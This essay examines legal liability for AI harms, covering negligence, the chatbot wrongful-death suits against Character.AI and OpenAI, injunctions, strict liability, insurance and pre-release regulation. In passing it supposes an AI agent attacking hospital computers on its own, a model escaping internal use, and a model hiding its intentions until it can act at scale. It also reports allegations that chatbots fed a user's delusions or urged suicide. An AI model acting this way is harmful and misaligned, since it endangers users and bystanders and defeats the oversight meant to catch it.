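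According to Mandagere, the panel by contrast compares a model that acts on its own to a child, whose acts usually do not break the chain of causation even when they are deliberate. The families might therefore find causation easier to prove in England if an AI agent had attacked a hospital's computers by itself than if a terrorist had used the same model to make a virus. This is odd, because the developer may have had equally good warning of both.

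In America, the families could cite the principle that someone else's crime does not excuse a defendant who was careless in making that crime likely. Ramakrishnan gives the example of *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which Florida's supreme court held that a laboratory with anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A developer that let someone steal a model capable of designing pathogens would be in much the same position. A developer that sold access to millions of customers would compare itself to a car dealer, who has no duty to check that buyers hold driving licences. California has also passed a law that stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

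### The chatbot lawsuits

The lawsuits now testing these rules concern individual deaths. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google over her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who killed himself in February 2024 after forming an intense emotional bond with a chatbot. Her claims included negligence and supplying a defective product, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product. The companies agreed to settle it and four related cases in January 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, so no jury will decide whether they were careless.

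*Raine v. OpenAI* is ongoing. Adam Raine's parents filed it in San Francisco in August 2025, claiming wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Raine's father opposed a request to coordinate the lawsuits against OpenAI, but the California Superior Court (2026) granted it in February 2026. There were twelve lawsuits at the time, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

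By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The litigation could last for years. In August the judge was still approving the team of lawyers who will lead it (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

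The complaint in *Raine* alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. It also alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. If a jury believed the complaint, the staff's objections would help to prove breach. The jury would not need to decide how dangerous advanced AI is, because the staff were asking for a short delay to finish work the company had already planned.

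Most of the people who died had used the chatbot themselves, but one pair of cases concerns a killing. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams was a bystander, like the victims in the release example. The families claim that ChatGPT had fed Soelberg's delusions. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit brought for Soelberg's estate, or to pause it while related claims went ahead in state court. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes the judge's reasoning that the cause of Adams's death and the cause of her son's are not necessarily the same question.

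Even so, her case is much easier than one brought by victims of an engineered virus. Her lawyers know who killed her and which chatbot he used, and the company may have a record of every word. The virus's victims might never learn which model helped to make it, if one did. The precautions in the chatbot cases, such as ending a conversation or alerting someone, are also familiar, and nobody needs a disputed forecast to see why they might be necessary. OpenAI can also presumably afford to pay damages for a few dozen deaths.

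### Who would pay

Ten thousand deaths, valued at $10 million each, are a loss of $100 billion. (An English court would award much less, since damages there mainly replace the income the dead would have provided to their dependants.) A developer with $20 billion cannot lose more than that, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other $80 billion.

This affects whether it runs the tests. If the developer accepts the minority's estimate and expects to pay for any disaster, the tests would save it $100 million on average (a quarter of 2% of $20 billion), which is exactly what they cost. If it believes the majority's estimate instead, they would save it only $500,000. A developer worth less than $20 billion would save money by skipping the tests even if it accepted the minority's estimate.

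Ramakrishnan adds that a company already facing a ruinous claim may take even greater risks. It could rush to build a more powerful model in the hope of earning what it owes, since a second disaster could hardly make its finances worse. And if a disaster killed everybody, nobody would be left to bring a claim or hear it.

### Whether a court could act first

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A court can grant one before anyone suffers harm, which would avoid most of the difficulties about causation and money, but the court must then base its decision on a prediction.

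English courts have long been cautious about stopping an activity before it causes harm. In *Attorney-General v Nottingham* (1904), the plaintiffs wanted to stop the city from treating smallpox patients at a hospital near homes. Eminent doctors disagreed about whether the disease could spread through the air to the neighbours. Mr Justice Farwell refused the injunction because the plaintiffs had not proved that it could. In an earlier case about a smallpox hospital in Manchester, the court had required a strong probability of harm, and English judges still use similar language.

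The doctors who feared airborne spread were at least partly right. In 1970 a smallpox patient at a hospital in Meschede, Germany, infected people on other floors whom he had never met. That outbreak shows that Farwell's rule can leave people unprotected for decades when a warning is sound but the proof comes late. It does not show that the Nottingham hospital endangered its neighbours, or that Farwell was wrong on the evidence he had.

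American courts have sometimes acted sooner. The Reserve Mining Company dumped about 67,000 tons of rock waste into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained asbestos-like fibres that got into the drinking water of Duluth, Minnesota. Breathing asbestos causes cancer, but nobody knew whether drinking it did. In April 1974 a federal judge closed the plant, which employed about 3,000 people, and an appeals court suspended the order within days.

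In *Reserve Mining v. EPA* (1975), the full appeals court could not find that harm was more likely than not, but it did find "a reasonable medical concern for the public health". It ordered the company to stop dumping in the lake, but gave it a reasonable time to find a site on land and let the plant stay open in the meantime. The dumping ended in 1980. Dissenting AI experts could likewise ask for a remedy that suits the uncertainty, such as a delay for tests.

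They would lack an important part of the legal basis for that order. The federal water pollution law of the time allowed the court to act against discharges that endangered health, without proof that anyone had fallen ill. No comparable American statute lets a court stop the release of an AI model because it endangers the public.

*Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981) did not depend on such a statute. A company with state permits was burying toxic chemicals above an abandoned coal mine next to an Illinois village. The villagers' experts feared that the ground would sink, break open the trenches and let the chemicals mix and explode, while the company's experts thought the site was safe. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close the site and dig up the waste, reasoning that a court need not wait for a highly probable disaster to happen. Justice Ryan agreed with the result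 but wanted a more flexible rule that would let courts act on a lower probability of harm when the possible harm was graver.

AI's dissenters need Ryan's rule. A 2% chance of an explosion is not a high probability, but under his approach it might justify a 90-day delay if the explosion would kill 10,000 people. An English judge following *Nottingham* would almost certainly refuse to order the delay. The rule also comes from a case, *Wilsonville*, about a nuisance at a particular place, where engineers could inspect the ground and the neighbours had an obvious right to sue.

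The dissenters would also have to learn of the release in time and persuade the court that a particular developer was about to wrong them. In England, people who want an urgent injunction must normally promise to compensate the defendant if they turn out to be wrong. A few researchers could not afford to make that promise if the injunction would cost the company $100 million.

Courts will act quickly on a specific threat. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco judge that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and would do so again. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order protected an identifiable person and affected only one account.

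### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

If courts will rarely act before harm occurs, the threat of liability has to make developers careful. Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence for this purpose, though many scholars prefer stricter rules. Foundation models can do almost anything with text or code, so they can cause many kinds of harm, and negligence covers nearly all of these harms. Products liability (the rules for defective products) applies only when someone sells or distributes a product. It would not cover a stolen model, or one that escaped while the developer was using it internally.

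Negligence also takes account of a model's benefits to people who do not pay for them. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from somebody's online wallet. A developer that had to pay for every such theft might stop its models from teaching programming, even though almost all the learners are honest. It might also make its models refuse to discuss safe doses of a common medicine. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it lacked a good enough reason to provide the help.

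The main weakness of negligence is that victims must prove what happened inside a secretive company. They may also struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent evaluators used to work for the large developers, may still own shares in them, and need their permission to test new models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a "behavioral malfunction" rule. If a model did something clearly wrong, such as urging a user to commit suicide, the victim's case would go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. A bolder version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful.

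This rule would help most if an AI agent attacked people by itself, because a human who did the same would be committing a crime. It fits the release example less well, since a model that gives a terrorist accurate instructions has in one sense worked perfectly. The families could reply that the model failed because the developer had trained it to refuse. In either case, the rule only lets their case reach a jury, and the developer could still call experts from the 70% to testify that its precautions were reasonable.

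The rule would not resolve Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages companies from studying risks. A company's findings may expose it to punitive damages, which courts add to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. A company may also choose the riskier option of publishing a model's weights to avoid creating evidence. When customers use a model through the company's own service, the company has records that could show what an attacker did, but it has no such records when people run the published weights themselves.

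Legislatures could partly correct this by adding damages against companies that fail to investigate or do not employ independent evaluators. Ramakrishnan also suggests a rule that would give a minority real power. If a developer omitted a safety measure that at least one comparable developer used, and the omission plausibly led to a catastrophe, the law could penalize the company and make its directors personally liable. One cautious company could then set a standard for the rest. This would not help the families in the release example, because both rivals skip the tests. Developers might also discourage one another from being the first to adopt a costly precaution.

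### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, the developer would have to pay if its model caused the deaths, whether or not its decision was reasonable, so the views of the 70% and the 30% would not matter. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* explains that American law already imposes this rule on activities such as blasting with dynamite, which remain seriously dangerous even if everyone is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that frontier AI development belongs in the same category. Choi also recommends strict liability for AI until society depends on the technology.

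Weil objects to negligence mainly because courts ask about individual precautions. If nobody knows how to make a certain kind of model safe, a court may be unable to name anything the developer should have done, apart from not releasing it. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the release itself negligent. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), for example, Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. Ramakrishnan is right about the law, but a court can reach that conclusion about a drug because doctors have seen what it does to patients. Nobody has yet seen what a new model does to the people it affects, and most specialists in the release example would deny that it is too dangerous to release.

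American judges may be unwilling to extend strict liability this far on their own. They have usually applied it to people who use dangerous things rather than those who sell them, and a leading summary of the law excludes activities in common use. English judges have left any general rule for especially hazardous activities to Parliament. Freshfields reports that England's strict liability for defective products generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical product. The Law Commission is reviewing that limit.

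A legislature could go further. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill from an organisation that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Under the bill, a frontier developer would be strictly liable if its model:

- killed at least 100 people or seriously injured at least 500,
- significantly disrupted critical infrastructure, or
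- caused at least $1 billion of property damage.

The bill would count harm from a single event or over any 12 months. It would cover only general-purpose models that can cause catastrophic harm and were trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that published a model's weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. Developers could not defend themselves by arguing that the model acted unexpectedly, or use contracts to pass the cost to smaller firms. Victims would still have to prove which model caused the harm.

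The bill would help the bereaved families far more than any reading of *Bolam*, but it would do less to make the developer listen to the minority before release. A company that sincerely puts the risk at one in 10,000 expects testing to save it very little, so under strict liability it will skip the tests and accept a small chance of ruin. A negligence court could at least find that a reasonable company would have given the 2% estimate some weight. Strict liability therefore has the least effect on overconfident developers, who should worry the dissenters most.

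Strict liability also does little about a loss too large for the developer to pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, and the other, which is more profitable, carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability, the company loses everything in either case if the damage occurs, so it chooses the second. Under negligence, it might owe nothing if it had chosen the first. This is a good argument, provided that courts can tell the careful choice from the careless one. If a judge would accept the majority's support as a defense for either choice, negligence gives the company no more reason to be careful than strict liability does.

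### Punitive damages for the disaster that did not happen

Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes Weil's answer to the problem of ruinous losses as strict liability, compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. Courts would award the punitive damages after a smaller accident, which AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) calls a "nearly catastrophic" disaster, to account for the much greater harm that the company had risked but not caused.

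To see how this might work, suppose that the developer in the release example has $20 billion, so that $80 billion of the feared loss is beyond its means. Suppose also that the fault behind the feared disaster has a 10% chance of first causing a smaller accident that kills ten people. To make the developer face the whole risk in advance, the court would divide the expected unpaid loss by the chance of that accident:

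punitive damages = (chance of disaster × unpaid loss) ÷ chance of smaller accident

The award is $16 billion on the minority's estimate (2% of $80 billion, divided by 10%) and $80 million on the majority's. The experts' disagreement no longer affects whether the developer is liable, but the court would still have to settle it to set the award.

The larger award would also be 160 times the $100 million loss from the ten deaths. The US Supreme Court has held that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation are constitutional, and that juries may not use them to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. English courts award punitive damages only in a few narrow situations. And nobody would ever impose the award if a disaster came without a smaller accident first, as might happen if a model hid its intentions until it could act on a large scale.

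### Whether insurers could do better

Compulsory insurance would give insurers a reason to study the risk too. To insure the whole $100 billion loss, an insurer would have to charge at least $10 million if it used the majority's estimate, or $2 billion if it used the minority's. An insurer could go bankrupt if it simply accepted the majority's estimate, so it might pay the five researchers to repeat their experiment on the new model, and offer the developer a lower premium for running the 90 days of tests.

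*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers make the companies they cover safer. Insurance can make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Insurers can counter this by inspecting customers, charging riskier ones more and funding safety research. They have sometimes done so, but they have also underpriced policies to win business or helped customers hide information that might be used in court. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks insurers could improve safety most where accidents are catastrophic and hurt people other than a company's own customers, since competition gives companies the least reason to prevent those accidents.

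Trout does not expect the market to provide such cover on its own, because ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. Trout recommends a narrow legal requirement that would encourage the main developers to form a specialised insurer, preferably one they own jointly, so that each has a reason to watch the others. But an insurer owned by the developers might share their optimism about the risk, and if it charged all of them a price based on the majority's estimate, the minority would gain nothing.

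The law professor Mark Geistfeld objects to strict liability because of the cost of insurance. According to an abstract that Robinette reproduces, many accident victims already have health insurance. If companies must insure the same injuries, customers pay for coverage twice, through their own premiums and through higher prices, and this could cost them more than the extra safety is worth. The objection is persuasive for common injuries, such as those caused by bad medical advice. It is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because such a rule should seldom lead to a payment and is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes.

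### Government control before release

Kevin Frazier, who wrote the AI Frontiers commentary, thinks it is too early to rely on lawsuits because judges without technical knowledge could shape AI in ways nobody intended. Frazier wants Congress to set uniform rules and has supported barring states from making their own. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, warns that such a ban could remove the accountability that is starting to develop and leave nothing in its place.

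In a 2024 newspaper article, Ramakrishnan called detailed regulation premature and preferred to build on the law of negligence. But by 2026, as dangerous capabilities were emerging, Ramakrishnan concluded that the law must require developers to investigate risks beforehand and must empower officials or independent experts to check their work. A regulator can demand tests without proving that anyone has been harmed, and can protect the public from a company that could never pay for the harm its mistakes cause.

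Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed a version of this. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, about as long as the tests in the release example take. Amodei opposes a general pause.

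Critics attack the plan from both sides. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to suit itself. The suspicion is reasonable, because a large developer can afford evaluators and delays that a small competitor cannot. But a plan that benefits Anthropic may also make the public safer, and outside testers could check at least some of the company's claims. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want much more, including a ban on superintelligent AI.

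The value of a power to block training depends on what the government has to prove. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) describes an earlier draft law, circulated in Congress by Anthropic, that would have let the government block a model only if it showed a court that catastrophe was imminent. Safety advocates thought the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under that standard, officials who accepted the minority's estimate of 2% would face much the same difficulty as the Nottingham hospital's neighbours. If the developer instead had to show that its model was acceptably safe, the same disagreement among experts would count against release.

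The choice of evaluators would matter almost as much. Evaluators could repeat the five researchers' experiment before anyone was hurt and see the developer's own test results, which outside critics cannot. But if the government hired only specialists who thought the danger far-fetched, they might never try the experiment. A law could require evaluators to consider credible dissenting evidence and, if they rejected it, publish their reasons, leaving out any details that would help an attacker.
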